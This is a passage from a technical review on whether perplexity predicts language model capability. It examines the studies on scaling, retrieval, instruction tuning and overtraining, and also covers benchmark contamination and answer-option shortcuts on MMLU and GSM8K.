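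With the formatting corrected, bits per character correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that the relation is logarithmic and that earlier researchers mistook a short section of the curve for a straight line.

The straight line and the logarithmic formula are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of scores. If one model scores 40, another scores 50 and a third has bits per character halfway between them, the straight line predicts 45 for the third and the logarithmic formula predicts 44.7. If the first two models score 10 and 50 instead, the predictions are 30 and 22.4. The study therefore challenges the straight line but supports the idea that models that are better at predicting code are also better at programming.

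### Why the studies disagree

Training data explain much of the difference between these results. Huang and colleagues' models came from many companies but still lay close to one line, probably because the companies trained their general-purpose models on broadly similar mixtures of web pages, books and code. The Korean corpora, apart from the public datasets, each contained a single kind of text. Perplexity is least reliable in this second situation, which is the one a developer faces when choosing between training corpora.

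The correlation also depends on the text used to measure perplexity. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. For GSM8K problems that the models solved by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than loss on either alone.

Changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama by their scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, at the same loss. The RedPajama models scored higher when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when they measured it on computer code. RedPajama contains a lot of code, so models trained on it can reach a low loss on code without being any better at conversation.

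Averaging over tasks makes prediction look more reliable. Suppose a model's score on each of 12 benchmarks is typically 4 points away from the value predicted from its loss, and these errors are independent. The error in its average score is then only about 4/√12, or 1.2 points. A smooth curve of average scores can therefore hide large errors on the one task a developer cares about.

Comparing a wider range of models can also make a correlation appear. Lourie and colleagues found no relation between loss and accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, in one set of models, but they found a trend in another set whose losses covered a wider range.

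### Why the line does not extend to lookups

All these correlations describe models that improved in the usual ways, by being larger, trained on more text or trained more effectively. Those changes improve predictions in many contexts at once, including some where the next words are a stock phrase and others where they are the result of a calculation. The slope relating perplexity to benchmark scores reflects the usual mix of the two. Lowering the loss with a lookup changes that mix, so the old slope no longer applies.

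Geng and colleagues' kNN-LM results give an idea of the size of the error. Llama-3-8B had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia than Llama-2-7B, 9.70 against 10.63, and scored 3.5 points higher on MMLU and 30.9 points higher on GSM8K. Adding retrieval brought Llama-2's perplexity down to 9.74, or 96 percent of the way in nats. A line through the two ordinary models would therefore predict gains of about 3.3 points on MMLU and 29.5 on GSM8K:

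| Benchmark | Change that the line predicts | Actual change with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +3.3 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K | +29.5 | −2.8 |

A line drawn through only two models is crude, and the newer model also had different training data. But no plausible slope would predict a slightly lower benchmark score from a large fall in loss.

Holding the training data fixed doesn't guarantee that systems with equal loss are equally capable either. Wang and colleagues' datastore held only text that GPT-2 had already trained on, and it lowered perplexity without improving the writing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared trained networks but never added a component to a finished one, so their results don't show that any two systems with the same data and loss are equally capable. A component can also improve benchmark scores without lowering loss. Engram beat a model with the same data and equal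 loss on most long-context tests.

Huang and colleagues recommend bits per character as a measure of ability, partly because evaluators can avoid contamination by continually replacing the test text. New text prevents a model from reciting the test, but a component that predicts common phrases well still has an advantage. The ∞-gram, for example, also lowered perplexity on newly written Wikipedia articles. Huang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target, as a warning about benchmarks, but it applies equally to bits per character.

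### Better predictors than average loss

The smallest change is to measure the loss on correct answers instead of general text. This works even where accuracy is uninformative. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, Mamba never beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge, but its loss on the correct answers followed the same kind of curve as on other tasks. In DataDecide, a set of experiments with 25 training corpora, likelihoods of this kind from small models predicted how the corpora would rank for a model with a billion parameters. The small models used 0.01 percent of the larger model's training computation.

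The loss on a correct answer ignores the wrong ones, however, so it can fall while the model still prefers a wrong option.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use worked solutions instead of bare answers. They have strong language models write solutions to the benchmark questions, then run each candidate model over the last 1,000 tokens of every solution. As in a perplexity test, the candidate generates no text. At each token, they record ten statistics, such as whether the solution's token was among the candidate's five most likely. They average each statistic in eight ways, some of which give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the candidate was uncertain, for a total of 80 proxy metrics.

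They tried to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. For each test, they chose or fitted a formula on four of the benchmarks and checked it on the other two. These are rank correlations with the models' real scores:

| Predictor | Average of six benchmarks | MMLU-Pro | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on web pages | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| One proxy metric | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
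| Three proxy metrics | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| All 80, linear formula | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The comparison favours the proxy metrics because they use solutions to the benchmark questions and scores from other benchmarks, while loss on web pages uses neither. Some of the models in each check were also used to fit the formula. All 18 models had received further training after learning to predict text, which helps to explain why web-page loss did much worse here than in Huang and colleagues' study of base models.

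When only one proxy metric was allowed, the one selected most often was the share of tokens where the candidate's top prediction matched the solution, with rare tokens weighted more heavily. This weighting reduces the influence of commas and other routine tokens, which dominate average loss.

Patel and colleagues also forecast the final scores of one base model, OLMo-3-7B, from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. Over ten benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 points with a proxy metric and 5.9 with loss on web pages. On MMLU, the error was 0.1 points with the proxy and 3.6 with loss, but on ARC-Easy it was 4.9 with the proxy and 0.1 with loss. These results come from a single training run, so they can easily depend on luck.

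*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the losses on individual tokens instead of averaging them. The researchers trained a small network, NeuNeu, to forecast a model's benchmark accuracy from its benchmark scores so far and the probabilities it assigns to 256,000 words of ordinary text. They trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs, then gave it the first 20 percent of new runs and had it forecast accuracy for the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve that predicts accuracy from average loss, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss.

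Token-level losses deserve only a little of the credit. Hu and colleagues attribute about 90 percent of the improvement to the flexible network and the earlier benchmark scores, and 10 percent to the token-level information. Adding the average loss to those earlier scores brought no benefit. The results for MMLU, in percentage points, follow the same pattern:

| Method | Average error on MMLU |
|---|---|
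| Always predicting the average score in the training data | 3.87 |
| Curve based on average loss | 3.57 |
| Network with earlier scores only | 2.11 |
| Network with earlier scores and token-level losses | 2.02 |

NeuNeu also picked the better of two training runs 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the curve. A developer who can run the benchmark a few times early in training will therefore usually learn more from those scores than from the loss.

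## Why does perplexity say little about instruction following?

Training a base model to be an assistant changes what counts as a good prediction. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example responses, the model still learns by predicting the next token, but usually only the response tokens count towards the loss. In reinforcement learning, there is no reference text to predict. The model writes its own responses, a program or a model of human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

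Instruction tuning can make a model worse at predicting web text. Suppose a question on a web page is followed by an answer 40 percent of the time and by another question 60 percent of the time. A base model that has learned these proportions exactly has an average loss of 0.67 nats at that point, the lowest possible. A tuned model that answers 98 percent of the time has an average loss of 2.36 nats on the same pages, although it is far more useful to someone who wants answers.

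If such points occur once in every 1,000 tokens, the change raises average loss by only 0.0017 nats, which increases perplexity from 10 to 10.02. Tuned models also usually receive instructions between special markers, so they can partly keep their old predictions for text without markers. Perplexity on web text may therefore rise or barely change while the model becomes much more useful.

### Exactly three bullet points

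Take the instruction "List the advantages of cycling to work in exactly three bullet points". A program can check the response by counting bullets, much as IFEval checks its own constraints. Suppose a model writes three sensible points, then stops with a probability of 0.3 and adds a fourth with a probability of 0.7. After a fourth point, it stops with a probability of 0.9. Every other token has a probability of 0.5 if the wording is ordinary and 0.3 if it is unusual. Three possible responses then compare as follows:

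| Response | Follows the instruction | Tokens | Total loss in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three points, ordinary wording | Yes | 21 | 15.07 | 2.05 |
| The same three points and a fourth | No | 28 | 18.48 | 1.94 |
| Three points, unusual wording | Yes | 21 | 25.28 | 3.33 |

The response with the lowest perplexity is the only one that breaks the instruction.

In practice, an evaluator would more likely measure the model's loss on a reference response, such as the first one. The model's tendency to add a fourth point would increase that loss by 1.20 nats, all on the final token. Raising the probability of each of the other 20 tokens from 0.5 to 0.55 would lower the loss by 1.91 nats, but the model would still break the instruction seven times in ten. A single reference also doesn't account for other valid responses. A model that always wrote three unusual points would follow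 the instruction every time, yet it might give the reference a very low probability.

A model can go from almost never following an instruction to always following it with little change in its perplexity on a reference response that follows the instruction. Suppose a model follows an instruction with probability p, and training removes every response that breaks it without changing the relative probabilities of the others. The log probability of each remaining response then rises by −ln p, regardless of its length. If the model originally followed the instruction 1 percent of the time, the gain is 4.6 nats. Over a 500-token response, that is 0.009 nats per token, which lowers perplexity by less than 1 percent.

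Reinforcement learning can have nearly this effect. A common version maximises the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal result is:

new probability of a response = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is 1 for exactly three bullets and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.2, the probability of each valid response relative to each invalid one is multiplied by 148. The model then follows the instruction 98 percent of the time, up from 30 percent. Perplexity falls only from 2.05 to 1.94 on the first response and from 3.33 to 3.15 on the third. It rises to 2.22 on the four-point response, which is still lower than on the valid response with unusual wording.

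### Perplexity before and after tuning

A rise in perplexity on ordinary text can also mean the model has lost abilities. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on narrow tasks such as judging film reviews and predicting Python code or the text of GSM8K problems. They measured perplexity on C4 web pages before and after fine-tuning.

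Tuning raised perplexity on web text, and larger learning rates, which make each training step bigger, raised it more. At a given learning rate, the increase was also larger for models with longer pretraining. So although longer pretraining lowered perplexity before tuning, beyond some point it could raise perplexity after tuning. Even with the learning rate that worked best on each task, longer pretraining eventually worsened the 30-million-parameter model's perplexity on web text after tuning on four of the six tasks shown.

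The experiment shows that tuning can raise perplexity on web text. Because these tiny models never became assistants, it doesn't show how much perplexity rises when tuning makes a large assistant more useful.

The same damage can go undetected if we measure only loss on the instruction data itself. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tuned four models with about a billion parameters each on conversations from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences. Tuning always lowered the models' scores on six general tests. Among models with the same training loss on the conversations, scores fell further for those tuned with higher learning rates.

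Their explanation is that doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the change in the network's internal representations but less than doubles the fall in loss. A model that reaches a given loss in large steps therefore ends up further from the original model.

### A better base model can make a worse assistant

Developers often choose a base model before they tune it, so they need to know whether the one with the lower loss will make the better assistant. Springer and colleagues tested this with OLMo-1B, an open model with published copies from many points in its pretraining. They tuned several of these copies on Anthropic-HH. For each copy, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the tuned version that followed instructions best. They measured this with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model (here Llama-3-70B-Instruct) compares a model's responses with those of a reference model.

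Before tuning, scores on general benchmarks kept improving as pretraining continued. After tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on AlpacaEval than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2 percent lower on several general benchmarks, roughly level with a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may depend on the amount of training data relative to model size.

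They suggest that longer pretraining makes a network more fragile. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of their small models, perplexity rose more in the ones pretrained for longer. They also analysed a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s reduces the loss by s², but noise then adds at least 2dγ²s to the loss, where d is the number of dimensions and γ² is the variance of the noise. Once the next feature's strength is below 2dγ², further pretraining makes the noisy network worse.

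Rofin and colleagues attribute more of the harm from tuning to the learning rate, which developers usually reduce towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, tuning harmed later checkpoints no more than earlier ones until the rate began to fall. The harm then increased suddenly, along with the network's sensitivity to noise. The number of training tokens had been growing throughout, so it can't be the whole explanation.

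This is a good objection to the OLMo-1B result, because the later copies also had lower learning rates. It is weaker against the experiments on small models. Springer and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero in every run there and still found more fragility after longer pretraining. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so those experiments don't fully separate the effect of longer pretraining from the effect of low learning rates. Rofin and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation.

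### Choosing a base model by its loss

If reducing the learning rate is the problem, a developer could keep it constant and accept a higher loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tried this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. In some runs they added mid-training, which is further training on selected high-quality data before fine-tuning.

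Their results allow a direct test of choosing by loss. The table compares the model with a constant learning rate with whichever other model had the lowest validation loss before tuning. (AlpacaEval scores are comparable only within a row, since the reference model can differ.)

| Model | Extra loss with constant rate, nats | AlpacaEval, constant rate | AlpacaEval, lowest-loss model |
|---|---|---|---|
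| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | 0.062 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | 0.102 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | 0.055 | 66.2 | 64.0 |

In the second row, the model with the higher loss followed instructions slightly better, even though the extra loss raises perplexity from 7.3 to 8.3. That difference would normally be enough to choose between two models of the same size. The lowest-loss model won only one of six comparisons, though by the largest margin in the table.

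Yano and colleagues conclude that a constant rate is consistently better after tuning, based on averages that include other tests. In the fifth row, that average depends heavily on GSM8K, where the constant-rate model scored 54.7 and the lowest-loss model 34.5. On the other six tests, the lowest-loss model averaged half a point higher. The safer conclusion is that loss differences of about 0.1 nats don't reliably predict which model will follow instructions better.

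Neither Springer and colleagues nor Yano and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, so their results don't show which base model would be the best starting point for it.

### A model trained with retrieval, then tuned

Retrieval can lower perplexity by much more than 0.1 nats. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) tested in *InstructRetro* whether it also leads to a better assistant. They started with an ordinary 43-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They trained one copy on another 100 billion tokens in the usual way and a second copy on the same tokens with RETRO's retrieval layers, which brought in passages from a database of 1.2 trillion tokens. The second copy had clearly lower perplexity on held-out text.

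They then tuned both copies on 128,000 examples of instructions and conversations, with the retrieval layers switched off. In the tests, both models received any relevant passages in the prompt. These are four of the eight tests with short answers:

| Test | Ordinary model | Trained with retrieval, layers off | Trained with retrieval, layers on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
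| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 53.9 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| DROP | 51.8 | 54.8 | 54.6 |

Across all eight tests, the model trained with retrieval scored 7 percent higher in relative terms. The average gain on three summarisation tests was 16 percent, but most of that came from a 39 percent gain in summarising government reports. The gains on the other two were 4 to 5 percent.

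Switching the retrieval layers off made almost no difference to the tuned model, so the improvement must lie in the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with retrieved passages taught the network to make better use of information in its context. If so, this is a real benefit of retrieval, but it differs from the help the system got from looking up passages when its low perplexity was measured.

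Tuning can matter more than training with retrieval. In an earlier study from the same group, *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), an ordinary model with passages in its prompt scored 24.4 on Natural Questions before tuning and 29.8 after it. A model trained with retrieval improved from 25.9 to 31.2. Tuning raised both scores by more than 5 points, while the gap between the models stayed at about 1.5 points.

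Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades responses in 80 short conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. The retrieval-trained model averaged 6.70 and the ordinary one 6.44. The retrieval-trained model did better at mathematics (3.15 against 2.35) and worse at coding (3.40 against 4.10), but with only ten conversations in each category, these differences could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues didn't report IFEval scores, so their study doesn't show whether training with retrieval helps a model obey constraints on length or format.

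The earlier kNN-LM experiments on reasoning and open-ended writing don't answer that question either, but a calculation suggests a risk. Suppose a tuned model stops after the third bullet with a probability of 0.98, and its datastore holds ordinary web pages, where lists are often longer. If the probability of stopping is 0.2 based on the neighbours alone, and the retrieval weight is 0.25, the mixed probability is 0.785. The model would break the instruction about one time in five instead of one in fifty. A datastore of well-formed responses, or a weight that falls when the neighbours are a poor match, might avoid this.

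### What perplexity can still measure

Loss on a reference response is most informative when few responses are valid, as with a date or the final number in a calculation. For a constraint such as a required number of bullets, an evaluator can look at the one token where the model must stop or continue, but it is usually simpler to have the model write the response and count the bullets. Average loss over whole responses isn't dependable even for choosing tuning settings. Yano and colleagues chose their learning rates by AlpacaEval score because lower validation loss didn't necessarily bring better results.

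Perplexity is more useful as a warning that tuning has damaged a model. If a tuned model becomes much worse at predicting encyclopedia articles or news, it may have lost knowledge or fluency that its users need. Some of the rise in perplexity may come from the intended change in behaviour, so developers also need to test abilities directly, on more than one benchmark. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that post-training can raise some benchmark scores while lowering others.

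Such a check should use text written by people, because generative perplexity, which is measured on the tuned model's own responses, can reward repetition. It can also be high for fluent but complex text, as Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) note in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They found that a simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, matched fluency ratings more closely.

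## Can benchmarks such as MMLU also be passed by recall and shortcuts?

A model can improve its benchmark scores, just as it can improve its perplexity, without getting better at solving problems. MMLU is a good example because it mixes factual questions with problems that have to be worked out. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*).

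One question asks when morning sickness is typically a problem. The answer, the first trimester, can't be worked out from the wording. Another lists the results of 15 rolls of a die, in which side 3 came up twice, and asks for the probability of side 3 with add-one smoothing. The model has to add 1 to the count for side 3 and 6 to the number of rolls, which gives 3/21, or 1/7.

Both questions count equally towards the score. Suppose 60 of 100 questions test facts, 40 need working out, and a model gets 70 percent of each kind right. Its score would rise from 70 to 76 if it improved either to 80 percent on the facts or to 85 percent on the problems. Even a right answer to the die question could come from recall, if the question was in the training data.

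A model can know a rule but fail to apply it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could recite the order of arithmetic operations but gave (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models told to answer without thinking first, found that cutting back their reasoning harmed accuracy less on many fact-based MMLU subjects than on quantitative ones. Scores for separate subjects are therefore more informative than the average.

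### Answering without the question

Hiding the questions is a simple way to check a multiple-choice test for shortcuts. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from MMLU and two other benchmarks. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter would. Llama-2-70B chose the right ending for 58.5 percent of the everyday situations in HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

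To test whether the models had memorised the answer key, the researchers gave them each question with four blank options, or with the correct answer repeated under all four letters. A model could then pick the right letter only by remembering it. The models barely beat the baseline in one case and did not beat it in the rest. They probably had not memorised the letters, but they could still have remembered the text of the answers.

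The options can contain clues to the answer. If three numbers are odd and one is even, the even one stands out. To measure how much such clues help, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*). The last column of the table gives an estimate of s, the share of questions the model can answer from the clues, assuming it guesses at random on the rest. With n options, the model's score is then s + (1 − s)/n.

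| Test | Random guessing | Options only | Share solved by clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 | 66 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. Its designers had GPT-4-Turbo write the additional wrong options. The extra options made guessing less likely to succeed, but they seem to have made the right answer easier to recognise.

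These figures measure the clues available to a model, not how much models use them. Qwen3-4B had trained on other questions from the same tests, and without that training it scored only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that is given the question also has less need for such clues.

Models that reason before answering can make more use of the answer options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 recent models on three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance when given only the options, without the questions. GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent this way on ARC, a test of school science.

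When models saw only the answer options, their written reasoning included some silly shortcuts. For a question about exothermic reactions, one model chose "car engine" because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the right answer to "gas stove", the model got it wrong. More often, models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the missing question. On MMLU, the inferred question matched the original in meaning 77 percent of the time when the model's answer was right, but only 13 percent when it was wrong. Inferring a question takes knowledge and some reasoning, so a high options-only score doesn't by itself show that a model relies on shallow clues. The researchers couldn't rule out that some models had trained on the questions.

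An evaluator can also keep the question and remove the options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) did this with 12 models on three sets of medical exam questions, and average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because many exam questions are too vague without their options. For example, "Which of these structures is the smallest?" can't be answered without a list of structures. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions in their own tests to keep only those that made sense without options and had a single right answer.

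### Option order and wrong answer keys

Every model tested in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) did worse on MMLU when the answer options were shuffled, though their order shouldn't matter to a model that knows the answer. *ABCD* (2026) found that many models scored highest on MMLU-Pro with the options in their original order, and that even small changes to that order could lower scores substantially. It attributes this to a preference for certain positions, but a model that remembered the published order would behave in much the same way.

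Some of MMLU's official answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49 percent of MMLU questions are faulty, based on 14 experts' checks of 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. Some faulty questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, some have several correct options, and others refer to missing material, such as an absent "equation 16".

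Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 percent of the questions checked. Ten leading models of the time scored between 55 and 60 percent on the whole subject, but between 86 and 93 percent on the questions without faults.

In professional law and formal logic, some models did as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better. Correct answers to the faulty questions would often conflict with the answer key, so Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the published answers.

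### New problems in an old style

The best evidence on contamination comes from GSM1k, a test designed to match the older GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write its 1,205 problems and kept them private. They matched the two sets by the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to find the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems.

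Scores fell by as much as 8 points on the new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points, and nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models lost little or nothing. For a model that scores about 80 percent, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, so a drop of 8 points is very unlikely to be chance, but a drop of 2 could easily be.

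Even Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems, so familiarity with GSM8K had inflated its score but couldn't account for most of it. Strong models may have lost so little because they could solve the problems without having seen them, or because their developers had removed test questions from the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a noticeable drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

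They also checked whether the models whose scores dropped most on GSM1k assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K. Each model's average log probability per character on the GSM8K test set had a rank correlation of 0.36 with its drop in score. A model's low perplexity on a benchmark's text can therefore be a warning that its score on that benchmark is inflated.

The probability a model gives a benchmark's text is an unreliable warning of overfitting, however. Mixtral-8x22B gave GSM8K the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, yet the two had similar drops in accuracy. The Llemma models gave GSM8K a high probability and lost very little accuracy, although their developers had found a few of its problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave GSM8K a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect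 that the process used to score its solutions during training passed on information about the correct reasoning. A developer can also overfit to a benchmark without any leak, by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

### A cleaner MMLU

MMLU-CF is an attempt to do the same for MMLU, but its results are harder to interpret. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, collected multiple-choice questions from public websites, reworded them and shuffled the options. In half of the eligible questions, they also replaced one option with "None of the other choices". GPT-4o scored 88.0 percent on MMLU and 73.4 percent on the new test. These are the scores at each stage of the rewriting:

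| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 79.8 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
| Reworded | 78.6 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Reworded and shuffled | 77.9 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| With "None of the other choices" as well | 73.4 | 58.2 | 57.1 |

Of GPT-4o's 14.6-point drop, 8.2 points came before any rewriting. Zhao and colleagues had deliberately chosen harder questions, so this part could reflect difficulty, contamination of MMLU or both. Rewording and shuffling lowered the score by another 1.9 points. The last change lowered it by 4.5 points, but it also makes a question harder, because the model may have to reject every other option instead of picking the most plausible one.

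Very different models kept a similar share of their advantage over random guessing, with GPT-4o keeping 77 percent and Llama-2-7B 71 percent. Harder questions would produce this pattern, whereas contamination would probably have affected some models much more than others.

There is more direct evidence that MMLU has leaked. Zhao and colleagues found that some models, given only an MMLU question, could reproduce its answer options exactly. When they made all three changes to MMLU's own questions, including adding "None of the other choices", GPT-4o's score also fell further than it had on the new questions.

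### Can current models recognise the questions?

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of memorisation in models released as recently as July 2026. They gave each model only the answer options of a medical question and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed 27 percent of the questions and the weakest 9 percent, as judged by another language model. On average, the 12 models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the others when they were shown the options, and 14.5 points more accurate when they were not.

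Even if memory caused the whole 7.4-point difference, it would add only about 2 points to the overall score of a model that could reconstruct 27 percent of the questions. Every model correctly answered most of the questions, between 56 and 71 percent, without being able to reconstruct them.

Reconstruction is an imperfect sign of memory. The models in Balepur and colleagues' study could infer many questions from their options, and easier questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. A model can also fail to reconstruct a question it trained on, so the effect of memory could be larger than 2 points.

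### Searching for leaked questions

An evaluator with access to the training data can search it for the test questions. A common method splits each question into overlapping sequences of, say, 13 tokens and flags the question if enough of them also occur in the training data. Developers use similar searches to remove test questions from the data before training.

This method misses copies with different wording. Changing one word in every dozen leaves no 13-token match, and a translation may share almost no sequences with the original. The morning sickness question is too short for a 13-token match unless the copy also includes some of the options. The search can also flag harmless text. One MMLU history question quotes a long passage from Thomas Paine's *Common Sense*, which must appear on many web pages that contain neither the question nor its answer.

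Copies of test questions reach the training data by many routes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several, including benchmark files, blog posts, teaching materials, instruction-tuning data and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites experiments with inexact copies, in which training on altered test questions helped almost as much as training on clean data from the same field.

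Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders often look for traces of it in a model's probabilities. They measure the model's loss on each test question and treat an unusually low loss as a sign that the model has trained on it. But losses also vary for other reasons, and a simply worded question can have a low loss even if it is new to the model. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which losses on seen and unseen text were hard to separate, and *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) warns that such signals may be much less informative for data from large-scale pretraining.

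A model's probabilities can provide evidence that a benchmark leaked into its training data even when they can't identify which questions leaked. Suppose a model's loss on unseen questions averages 1 nat per token, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between questions, and that training on a question once lowers its loss by 0.03. If the losses follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the two averages would correctly classify questions as leaked or new only 52 percent of the time. But if an evaluator compared 1,000 leaked questions with 1,000 new ones that were otherwise just as predictable, their average losses would differ by about 2.2 standard errors.

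### Familiar wording is not enough

If benchmark scores came mainly from familiarity, models should do best on tasks that resemble their training data. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) tested this by comparing benchmarks with two training datasets, the Pile and C4. Its similarity measures included shared word pairs, vectors meant to capture meaning, and the model's perplexity on the questions. None of the measures had a statistically significant correlation with scores on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of reasoning and knowledge tests.

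For Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on the Pile, the correlation between a task's score and perplexity on its questions was only 0.09. Within each task, the questions the model answered correctly were no closer to any training document than those it got wrong.

Two tasks that used forum posts show that tasks with almost the same wording can differ in difficulty. A model could tell whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, but it could only guess whether the post was written before or after noon.

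The evidence against a link is weaker than it first appears. Pythia's scores on BIG-bench Lite were mostly close to chance, which left little variation to explain. Flan-T5 XL, the best of the three models tested, had the strongest correlation, at −0.67. It did better on tasks whose word pairs were distributed more like those in its training data. The correlation did not meet the strict significance threshold that Yauney and colleagues used because they were testing many correlations at once. Similarity also mattered within a single task, since scores on the forum task fell as the researchers translated more of each post out of English.

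Yauney and colleagues' results make it unlikely that general resemblance to the training data explains most of the differences in scores, though they don't claim to have disproved the similarity hypothesis and didn't test MMLU. Having the exact question and answer in the training data could still help a great deal.

### Scores near the ceiling

GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU in 2020. By mid-2024, the leading models had reached 86 to 88 percent, close to the 89.8 percent that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts. That left little room for improvement, because if 6.5 percent of the questions are faulty, a model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 95 percent.

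By late 2026, the best models are near the ceiling on MMLU and on at least parts of MMLU-Pro. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, correctly answered 97.5 percent of a filtered set of 1,118 MMLU-Pro mathematics questions. In the same study, GPT-4.1-mini scored 95.3 percent when the software accepted answers in flexible formats, but 70.9 percent when it required a strict format. Formatting can therefore affect scores far more than any difference in ability between two strong models.

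The top models also score close together on medical exams. In September 2026, the two best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study both scored 94.7 percent on MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The four leading models were too close to rank reliably.

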